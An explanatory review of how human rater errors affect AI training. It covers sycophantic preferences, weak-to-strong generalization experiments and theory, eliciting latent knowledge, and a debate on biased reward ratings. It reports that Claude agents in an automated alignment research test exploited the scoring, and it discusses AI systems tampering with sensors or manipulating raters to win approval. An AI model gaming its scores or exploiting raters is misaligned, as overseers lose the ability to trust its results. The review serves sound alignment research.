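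The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It usually preferred the truthful explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false answer 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was a correction with no explanation, it preferred the false answer for 95% of all misconceptions, probably in part because it favored detail. The false answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The test shows how a capable but sycophantic model might get false answers preferred over true ones, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary answers would mislead raters.

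TruthfulQA has become a poor guide to current models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Adding a user's mistaken belief to the question makes the test harder to pass from memory. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often favor the user's mistake on benchmarks including TruthfulQA.

### Error or disagreement about values?

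Two raters can differ because one made a mistake or because they want different things. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these causes in Anthropic's comparisons. They scored every pair with eight strong reward models. The human label conflicted with the scores of all eight models on 7.1% of pairs, and with those of five to seven models on another 18.7%. The researchers then sampled 160 pairs and asked three people to judge each one and explain their reasoning.

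In pairs where all eight reward models and most of the new judges contradicted the original label, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. In one pair, a user who had already mentioned board games asked for other date ideas, and the rater preferred an answer that suggested board games again. In pairs where the new judges disagreed with each other, only 2% were plain mistakes, while 37% came from different thresholds for calling an answer good or harmful, 29% from different criteria, and 28% from questions with no single good answer, such as what to do on a trip.

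Disagreement among raters is therefore a poor sign of error in this dataset, though the samples are small. If the 64% applied to every pair whose label all eight reward models contradicted, such plain mistakes would make up about 4.5% of the dataset. The true share could be higher, because the reward models may share the raters' biases and agree with their wrong labels.

Judgments of harm are harder to classify. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In three pairs of prompts, the researchers considered the two prompts to be the same request in different words.

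| Request | Average rating of each wording | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The Goldman Sachs pair | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The second and third pairs had about as many inconsistent raters, but their average ratings changed by very different amounts. For the app, individual changes nearly cancelled out, as random errors do. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't remove that difference. It may not be an error, though. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. One wording mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", and a reader could reasonably think that these aren't equally dangerous.

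Ghafouri and colleagues also measured each rater's consistency. They divided the variance of the rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, with ratings above 50 counted as "harmful".

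The 18.6% is difficult to interpret. In the paper's simulation, panels of five raters judged each prompt. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Small panels also change some verdicts by chance, so a fair test would also count the changes between random halves of the raters.

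A larger problem is that this measure of inconsistency compares a rater's scores for different prompts on the same theme, rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. A rater who considers all requests about self-harm dangerous will score them similarly and count as consistent, while one who distinguishes requests for help from requests for instructions will give varied scores and count as inconsistent. Removing the second rater would favor a stricter view of harm without removing an error.

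Carelessness could also produce the 13-point difference. Suppose a prompt deserves a rating of 90, and a rater answers at random a third of the time, with those random answers averaging 50. The rater's average is then ⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 50, or about 77, which is 13 points too low. Random answers move average ratings toward the middle of the scale, so they make harmful prompts look milder. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They did not train reward models with and without the inconsistent raters, and they leave open whether removing those raters would help.

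Repeated ratings give clearer evidence of error. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 57% of these the content gave no basis for a preference, and that in 32% the rater had weighed legitimate considerations differently each time. Both kinds of inconsistency would partly average out over many ratings, unless something like wording or position pushed many raters the same way.

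### How much of the error is systematic?

Much of the variation in human preferences is hard to predict. Sharma and colleagues' regression predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about the same as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied still contradicted 26% of the human labels after training on them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched it both before and after that training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted it both times. The reward model therefore failed to learn many of the doubtful labels, as one would expect if a large part of the error is random.

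Random slips explain only some of the quarter or so of choices that these models can't predict. Others reflect personal tastes or pairs of nearly equal quality. The choices the models predict correctly also include systematic errors, because a model that learns a bias shared by raters will make the same errors they do.

Measuring raters' systematic error requires a standard from outside the ratings, and the size of the error depends on the task. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers' rate of reporting factual errors was 5 points lower than the researchers' for cautious text and 22 points lower for authoritative text. The average preference for responses that agreed with the user was at most about 11 points, and much of that preference was justified.

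## Can a more capable model see past its supervisor's errors?

A more capable model can often give more accurate answers than the labels it is trained on. How much more accurate depends largely on how easily it can reproduce the supervisor's errors. Most of the evidence comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a small model represents the human rater and a larger one represents a future model more capable than its raters. Researchers use tasks with known answers so they can measure how many of the supervisor's errors the larger model reproduces.

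### How the experiment works

The experiment takes three rounds of training. Researchers first fine-tune a small model on true labels to make the supervisor. The supervisor then labels new items, and the researchers fine-tune the larger student on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, which the student could have reached with a perfect supervisor. The performance gap recovered is

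PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is as accurate as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is less accurate.

A student with a higher PGR isn't always more accurate. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, label photographs for two newer models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42.

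### Results from 2023

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the margin varied a lot by task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even for the largest gaps in size, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
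| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

The last task is the closest to how developers use ratings, and it had the worst results. Its "true labels" were human preferences. Random errors in the test labels barely affect PGR, because they shrink both gaps in the formula by the same factor. But if raters share a systematic error, answers that reproduce it are scored as correct.

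Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning. They expect that with unlimited data, ordinary training would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap (a PGR of zero).

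When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Ordinary overfitting comes from seeing the same examples repeatedly, but these students were learning patterns of error that carried over to new items. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with the end of training, but finding that moment requires true labels. Stopping according to the supervisor's labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best moment would have.

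In preliminary tests, some standard remedies for noisy labels made no difference, including a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels and heavier penalties on large weights. This makes sense if the supervisor's errors follow patterns, because these remedies mostly work by making isolated wrong labels harder to memorise.

Other changes helped on particular tasks. For chess, Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models in which each model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one. This raised PGR for the largest students. For the preference task, first training the student to predict the conversation text, without the ratings, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

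Fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels also made the true labels easier to predict from a student's internal activations. A linear classifier trained on those activations with true labels was 72% accurate before the fine-tuning and 78% after, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on true labels. After the fine-tuning, the classifier was noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers, so some of the students' imitation of the supervisor affected only their answers.

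### The confidence loss

The most effective change on the language tasks was an extra loss term that makes the student more confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

In ordinary training, the target for each item is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "true". The confidence loss replaces this with a mixture,

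target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict,

where the verdict is 1 if the student currently leans toward "true" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and the student gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student up toward 80%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training makes the student more confident that the statement is false.

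The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore first learns from the supervisor what the task is. Once α exceeds one half, the student's own prediction outweighs the supervisor's label, even when the supervisor assigns that label full confidence.

A student trained this way could be rewarded for confidently giving every item the same answer. To prevent this, the researchers adjust the cut-off for "true" so that exactly half of each batch falls above it. This works because they had balanced the datasets, and they consider it practical only for tasks with few possible labels.

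Students trained with the loss copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes and overfit less during training. But the loss reinforces the student's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, so the student must already be more capable than its supervisor. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary training, and on some datasets it helped little or lowered accuracy.

### Are human errors easier to imitate?

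Burns and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how well human supervision would work, because future models will learn from so much human text that they may imitate people far more easily than these students imitated small models. Such a model might become a human simulator, giving the answer a person would give even when it could give a more accurate one. The test that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt was an extreme version of this imitation, and almost all of the gain disappeared.

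Their second warning is that the students' pretraining text contained human discussions of many of the same tasks, so a few imperfect labels may have been enough to bring out knowledge that people had written down. Knowledge that no person has could be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses this, since its students had never trained on class labels and still did better than AlexNet.

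### What a student inherits

The theory explains how a student can improve on labels it is trying to match. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict a number and train on squared error. They define the *misfit* as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under certain conditions,

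student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The trained student's mean squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the mean squared difference between their predictions. If the supervisor's error is 5 and that difference is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof is geometric and treats each possible set of predictions as a point, with squared distance measured by the average squared difference. Training finds the point closest to the supervisor among those the student can reach. Suppose the truth is also within reach, and that any mixture of two reachable points is reachable too. Then moving from the student's point toward the truth can't reduce the distance to the supervisor, because the student's point is already the closest. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must therefore meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras's theorem, the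 squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from student to supervisor plus the squared distance from student to truth.

The condition on mixtures holds if researchers keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a weighted sum of its outputs. The proof also assumes unlimited data. For n labels and a model whose best possible fit to the truth has a squared error of ε, Charikar and colleagues add error terms that grow with √ε and shrink with the fourth root of n. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

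Classification needs a different version of the guarantee, which *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves for a training method that reverses the usual direction of the loss between student and supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the conditions on mixtures and on the student being able to represent the truth, but its bound on the gain is the misfit minus a residual, so it guarantees a gain only if the misfit is larger than the residual.

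#### Equal supervisors, different students

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the supervisor's error into two parts. The student *inherits* the part that it can represent and *filters out* the rest. For squared error and a student that finds the best fit among weighted sums of fixed features, given unlimited data,

supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error,

student's error = floor + inherited error.

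The *floor* is the error the student would have even with true labels, because its features can't fully represent the truth. The student does better than its supervisor exactly when the filtered error is larger than the floor. If the floor is zero, the gain equals the misfit, as in the result of Charikar and colleagues. Scatter that averages to zero and is unrelated to the item is always filtered out, because no feature of the item can represent it.

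In their example, the supervisors are equally accurate in two cases, with an average squared error of 5, and the student's minimum error is 2. In the first case, 4 of the supervisors' 5 points of error lie outside what the student can represent, so it inherits 1 and ends with an average squared error of 2 + 1 = 3. In the second case, the student can represent 4 of the 5 points, so it inherits those and ends with 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisors.

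Suppose the items are answers to be scored, and the student can take account of an answer's tone but not its topic. The true score depends partly on the topic, which gives the floor of 2. If the supervisor's errors are mostly about topics, the student can't learn most of them. If they come mostly from overrating a confident tone, the student learns most of them and filters out only those about topics.

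#### When more capacity helps

If the student also has enough capacity to take account of topic, its lowest possible error falls from 2 to 0 because it can represent the whole truth. But it can also represent all of the supervisor's errors.

| Supervisor's error from tone and from topic | Error of a student that uses tone only | Error of a student that uses both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
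| 4 and 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The extra capacity makes the student worse in the first row and better in the second. In general, a new feature helps if the part of the truth it adds to the student's predictions is larger than the part of the supervisor's error it adds. With true labels, a new feature could only help.

In this theory, a student that can represent any function and has unlimited data ends up exactly as good as its supervisor, so a student's advantage has to come from features that fit the truth better than they fit the errors. Pretraining can supply such features, but a larger model doesn't necessarily have them. Charikar and colleagues found that with little pretraining data, a less expressive model could learn better features than a more expressive one and so be the stronger model. Size also didn't help the students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels for tissue images.

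The misfit can also mislead anyone who treats disagreement with the supervisor as a sign of improvement. A student that ignores topic disagrees with its supervisor about topics whether the supervisor is right or wrong about them. Li and Cai constructed two cases with the same supervisor labels and the same student predictions, so the misfit is 1 in both. The student's error is 3 points lower than the supervisor's in one case and 1 point higher in the other. Telling the two cases apart requires information about the true labels.

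Li and Cai also simulated groups of supervisors to test how well a supervisor's accuracy predicts its value to a student. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they were structured. All of their experiments are synthetic, and the exact results cover only squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. It is still unknown how often a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in practice.

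### Filtering by stopping early

A large neural network can represent almost any pattern of errors, so limits on what a student can represent don't explain why large students improved on their supervisors. The result depends instead on which patterns the student learns first. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses this for linear regression, where the student copies the supervisor's error one for one along the directions it has learned so far and suppresses it along the others. The paper also finds that if the supervisor can't capture part of the truth, the student can't avoid learning to leave that part out, even if it could have learned it from true labels.

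*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) works through an example with neural networks trained on artificial images. Each image contains clues to its class, which may be easy or hard, along with irrelevant background. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be an easy clue and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that can't use hard clues, so it does no better than chance on images without an easy one. The student has a second layer and could classify every image correctly.

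The supervisor correctly labels images that show both a dog's face and its tail because it recognizes the face, and the student can learn from these labels that a tail also indicates a dog. The supervisor's labels for images with only a tail are wrong as often as they are right, so they largely cancel out. The student can learn this way only if images with both clues are much more common than images with only a tail.

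With plenty of data, the student reached almost perfect accuracy while still contradicting many of its training labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fitted every label, its error returned to about the supervisor's level. With little data, the student fits the labels partly by memorising backgrounds, which ruins its accuracy unless it has enough images to learn the clues as well.

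Too many labels can also stop a student from improving on its supervisor. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), students trained until they fitted their labels completely could need an intermediate number of labels to improve. In the simplest setting, student and supervisor choose from the same set of rules, so enough labels let the student reconstruct the supervisor's rule, including its mistakes.

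A student model can improve greatly on its supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied networks in which only the last layer learns and the student is wider than the supervisor. For one simple kind of task, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error quarters the student's. With other tasks, or when training stops at other times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

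*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) adds three conditions for the student to improve. The pretraining data must contain a detectable signal relevant to the new task, the supervisor must be informative, and the training steps must not be too large. Under these conditions, the student's accuracy improves at first, then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's noise.

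### Experiments with newer models

The largest gain in recent experiments came from AI agents that did the research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a test in which Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, supervised the newer Qwen 3-4B-Base on a chat dataset. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97.

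That number is weaker evidence than it looks. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had access to an evaluation server. PGR can't be calculated without true labels, so every score gave the agents some information about the right answers. Nobody would have that information when supervising a model on questions that people can't answer. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. The experiment shows that a student can recover nearly the whole gap on one dataset when someone can check its answers.

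*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker models can also help stronger ones during pretraining, using language models built on the Llama 3 and Qwen3 designs. Larger teachers weren't always better. In a run on 300 billion tokens, the student did better on later tasks with a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher than with an 8-billion-parameter one. This is an easier setting than learning from a rater, because the student also learns from the text itself and can use it to correct the teacher's mistakes.

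#### Where students fail to improve

Fine-tuning a model on a much weaker supervisor's labels can make it worse. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning than before. They had already learned a lot about chess from recorded games, and the supervisor's bad moves apparently displaced some of that knowledge. A positive PGR doesn't rule this out, since it means only that the student outperformed its supervisor.

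Training on a weaker model's outputs can also fail to improve mathematical reasoning. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on weaker models' solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and it gained no reasoning ability. One plausible reason is that a written solution shows the student each faulty step to copy, whereas a yes-or-no label gives the student little information about how the supervisor reached it.

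They also examined *label refinement*, in which the strong model sees some of the supervisor's answers as examples and writes new answers to train on. This did better than direct training in earlier work, but worse than training on good answers. In their mathematical model, the strong model has several hidden ways of answering and must infer the right one for the task from the examples. Because of the supervisor's errors, it still gives some weight to the wrong ones, however many examples it sees.

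Somerstep and colleagues proved that both methods leave an error in this model that more data can't remove. They also constructed a procedure that reaches the truth by working backwards from the supervisor's answers to the mixture of hidden ways of answering that produced them. It requires knowing the form of the distributions, and they consider it impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. So the data can contain the information needed to correct the supervisor even when the usual methods fail to extract it.

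*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that, in work since 2023, students trained on a weak supervisor's labels have continued to do worse than those trained on true labels. It proposes training only on the labels that seem trustworthy. The supervisor's errors do more damage when the new items differ from those it learned on, because it can be confidently wrong about them.

A student model's preparation can determine whether it learns anything useful from poor supervision. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning with few problems, noisy rewards, or rewards based on the models' own outputs. Models that reached their maximum reward quickly had memorised their training problems. The models that generalised gained reward more slowly, and their scores on new problems rose with it.

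Llama3.2-3B-Base, a small model, at first failed in all three settings. It succeeded in all of them after Rahman and colleagues pretrained it further on relevant text and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. This fine-tuning was necessary, and the extra pretraining strengthened the effect of fine-tuning.

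## Does training on human labels yield a predictor of judgments or of truth?

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on human labels yields a predictor of human judgments, because a model that predicts the raters' mistakes fits their labels better than one that always gives the true answer. Real training stops short of that limit, and researchers disagree about how far. A model's outputs can also differ from what it represents internally, so a model that gives a common wrong answer may still contain information about the right one.

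### Why mistakes favor a predictor of judgments

Suppose people answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 wrong, all because of one misconception. A truthful model assigns 99% probability to the true answer to each question, while an imitator assigns 99% to the answer people would give. Both models fit the 9,900 correct labels equally well. The imitator assigns each of the 100 wrong labels a probability of 99% and the truthful model assigns it 1%, so each is 99 times as probable under the imitator. Together, the wrong labels provide 100 × log₂ 99, or about 663, bits of evidence for the imitator.

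A learner that also prefers simple models could still pick the truthful one. If it gives one bit of description length the same weight as one bit of fit, it picks the truthful model when that model's description is more than 663 bits shorter, which is about 83 characters of plain text. But the evidence against the truthful model grows with the dataset, so with a million questions and the same share of mistakes, its description would have to be about 66,000 bits shorter.

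When rater errors are random, training doesn't favor a model that imitates raters over a truthful one, because the two are the same model. If people mislabel 1% of the questions at random, no model can predict which labels are wrong, so the best prediction is 99% for the true answer to every question.

An imitator doesn't always answer wrongly where raters err, since its top answer is wrong only where the raters' most common answer is.

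### Telling mistakes from preferences

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that even with unlimited data on human behavior, it is hard to correct for people's mistakes by inferring what they want from what they do. A perfect predictor of behavior doesn't reveal which parts of it are mistakes. Identifying them requires a model of human error, and the usual model, in which people choose the best option apart from random errors, is inaccurate.

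Suppose raters score each answer by its quality, plus one point if it sounds confident. They may care only about quality and be misled by a confident tone, or they may think a confident tone is worth a point and be making no mistake. Both explanations predict every score exactly, and neither is obviously simpler. Collecting more ratings would give a more precise estimate of the bonus but wouldn't show whether it is an error.

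Random error averages out without anyone having to decide what the rater values, but a stable bias looks just like a stable preference. Telling bias from preference requires information from outside the ratings, such as how people score the same answers after checking the facts.

### The diamond in the vault

Questions of fact raise a similar problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would then record. People judge which predicted videos look good. The system searches for actions that lead to such videos and carries them out.

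Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, and people couldn't follow the actions well enough to notice the tampering. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

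People supply the reporter's training labels. They label only easy cases, in which a weak AI ran the vault and they can see everything that happened. The hope is that the reporter will then answer honestly in hard cases too. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond's position and reports the matching category.
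- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: obvious theft or tampering | No | No | No |
| Training: tampering that fooled the labeller | Yes | No | Yes |
| After training: tampering that nobody could see | None | No | Yes |

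In the first two rows both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss and training favors neither. Training on the third row favors the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues remark that the human simulator is in a sense the correct account of the labels, since people produced them by watching the video and drawing conclusions.

Most of their analysis omits the third row and assumes that people make no errors in training. Even then, the data can't guarantee an honest reporter. Better labels would remove a pressure toward the human simulator, but they wouldn't push training toward the direct translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a chatbot. If its example answers contain no mistakes, nothing in them favors telling the truth over saying what the questioner thinks is true.

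This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, even if that situation is unlikely. They also think ordinary training could plausibly produce the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what happened, and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer.

### What could tip training either way

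If the labels don't determine which of the two reporters training produces, other factors will, including how complicated each reporter is. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, but it needs a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason. If the predictor divides the world into objects much as people do, the mapping is simple. If its concepts are very different, the human simulator may be simpler than the translator.

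Researchers have looked for training rules that penalize the human simulator. A person who sees only the video can't tell what is happening off camera, so a simulated person's answers barely change when hidden facts change. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* therefore discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to the predictor's internal state. It also gives a counterexample, in which a reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would vary and respond to the state, but they would be no more honest. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

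The result may also depend on what kind of simplicity training favors. In another 2015 post, Christiano compared a video labeller that predicts which label a person would assign with one that relates videos to descriptions roughly as a human brain does. The two could disagree on a video that shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". The first may answer "apple", because a person might take the money. Christiano expected a search for short programs to find the first labeller and a search for small circuits to find the second. A short program can describe a very long computation, including one that simulates a person, whereas a small circuit can do only a little computation.

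Pretraining also matters, because it gives the model concepts before any rater is involved. EleutherAI, a research group that has repeated the weak-to-strong experiments, describes a way to rely more on those concepts. Once a student has outperformed its supervisor, it relabels its own training data, and a fresh copy of the student trains on the improved labels. This should keep the model closer to what it learned in pretraining. It also limits the damage from overfitting, because a new copy that reproduces those labels perfectly is still no worse than the first student. It can't remove mistakes the first student has already learned.

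### Yudkowsky's item 20

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 20, which *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes in full, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns a distorted description of what people want. He claims that if a system perfectly learned and maximized what raters reward, people would die. He attributes the distortion to the environment rather than the learner, because the best predictive explanation of human answers includes the errors.

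The claim about the best explanation follows from how fit is calculated, provided there is enough data. Most of the dispute is about two separate questions, whether training finds that explanation and whether maximizing a distorted score would be fatal. The answer to the second depends on how large the distortions are and how hard the system searches for them.

#### The robustness result

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is an online dialogue between two invented characters, the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia cites a finding by Rolnick and colleagues that networks can learn to read digits from twenty noisy labels for every clean one. She asks why biased human ratings should then do anything worse than slightly reduce performance.

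In the comments, a critic of item 20 made the same argument and added that the networks performed well even when errors favored an easily confused digit. A defender replied that the right label in those experiments was always at least as common as any wrong one. When a wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from almost 90% to about 50%. The same reasoning implies that the network would learn the wrong answer in the cases item 20 is about, where people's most common answer is wrong.

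The critic objected that labeling 1s as 7s often, but less than half the time, is also a simple and predictable error. If networks learn such errors, their accuracy should fall steadily as the errors become more common, but it didn't. According to the defender, the network does learn the error, but as a probability. If 20% of 1s are labeled 7, the network gives 7 a probability of about 20% for an image of a 1. Its top answer stays 1 until 7 becomes the more common label.

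The defender is right that a trained network's probabilities come close to the frequencies of the recorded labels. Theory predicts this, and Xie and colleagues found it in their networks. A reply noted that when errors were spread evenly across the wrong labels, accuracy fell sooner than this account predicts, even though the correct label was still the most common. Limited training probably explains the early drop, since it disappeared when Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch.

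But the experiment doesn't support item 20 either. Its errors were random, and no digit had a wrong label that clearly outnumbered the right one. The defender conceded that the experiment was not very relevant to the question. The crowd-labelled tweets of Chong and colleagues are a closer test. For many of the words, most workers chose a wrong label, and the model learned most of the errors.

#### How many errors did the students copy?

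The critic also cited the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, in which larger students kept doing better with the same supervisor. The defender answered with a rough estimate from the paper's language-task charts. When there are two possible answers, a student is wrong whenever it agrees with a wrong label or disagrees with a right one.

| Supervisor's label | Share of items | Student agrees with it | Student's errors, as a share of all items |
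|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

By this estimate, the student is wrong on 34% of items and repeats its supervisor's mistake on 28%. The defender concluded that copied errors were already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

Another commenter pointed out that this counts every shared mistake as a copied one, which assumes that a student trained on true labels would have been right on every item the supervisor got wrong. Some items are hard for both models, and models of the same family share quirks, so they would make some of the same mistakes even if both had learned from true labels. When student and supervisor are about the same size, nearly all of the overlap arises this way. The commenter's strongest reason to doubt that the encouraging results were relevant came from other experiments in the same paper, where students mostly copied errors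 that were easy to predict.

The student's ceiling, its accuracy when trained on true labels, helps correct the defender's estimate. If the student would still have been wrong on 20% of the items, the supervisor's labels added a net 14 percentage points of error, not 28. If it would have been wrong on 10%, they added 24. In both cases the supervisor's labels cause a large part of the error, so the objection weakens the defender's estimate more than it weakens the conclusion.

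Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which the critic took as evidence that larger models don't copy more. This evidence is ambiguous because larger models also make fewer mistakes of their own. According to a further comment, careful early stopping could probably prevent accuracy from falling on most tasks as students keep growing, but accuracy would level off because training would have to stop so early. Accuracy could still fall with size if larger models got faster at learning the supervisor's errors than at learning the task.

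The critic later narrowed the claim, writing that the results show item 20 isn't an obvious cause of disaster, but that labelling mistakes will make some things go wrong.

#### The limit or the path?

Further comments, written in the voices of the two characters, addressed the underlying disagreement more directly. Doomimir argues that a model doesn't need superhuman ability to work out that a bribe changes a rater's answer. People find that idea simple, he says, so any learner with a similar sense of simplicity will too, and pretraining on human text makes the idea even easier to learn.

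Simplicia accepts that searching all possible programs for the one that earns the most approval would find one that manipulates the raters. But developers instead start from a pretrained model, adjust it a little, and stop early, and each of these choices affects which solution training finds. Simplicia thinks current language models use human concepts to reason but don't reason about the people who rate them. Doomimir replies that models already exploit raters' mistakes, and that larger models do so more.

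The argument from the best predictor can't settle this, because it describes where training would end if nothing stopped it. Experiments can measure how close today's models are to that endpoint, but a more capable model or a longer training run could get closer.

### Do small errors matter?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why a score that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic, rather than losing some value where it is wrong and working well elsewhere. Wentworth agrees that a score is harmless if it is never more than slightly wrong. But in many situations human ratings are extremely far from what people want, and he thinks the word "bias" hides this because it suggests a small shift.

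Suppose the learned score of every option is within ε of its real value. The option with the highest score is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the chosen option's score can be at most ε too high and the best option's score at most ε too low. Now suppose the score is exactly right for all but one in a million options and is 10 points too high for that one. The average error is only 0.00001 points, but a search through all the options may well pick the overrated one. A low average error on a test set therefore doesn't ensure that a system searching many options will choose a good one.

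Tyre wasn't fully convinced that the problem lies only in unusual cases. At 20, Tyre tried to maximize the number of pages read per day and ended up reading lighter books. This looked like the ordinary failure of a rough measure in a familiar situation. It still fits the calculation, though, because page count overrates light books by much more than a small ε.

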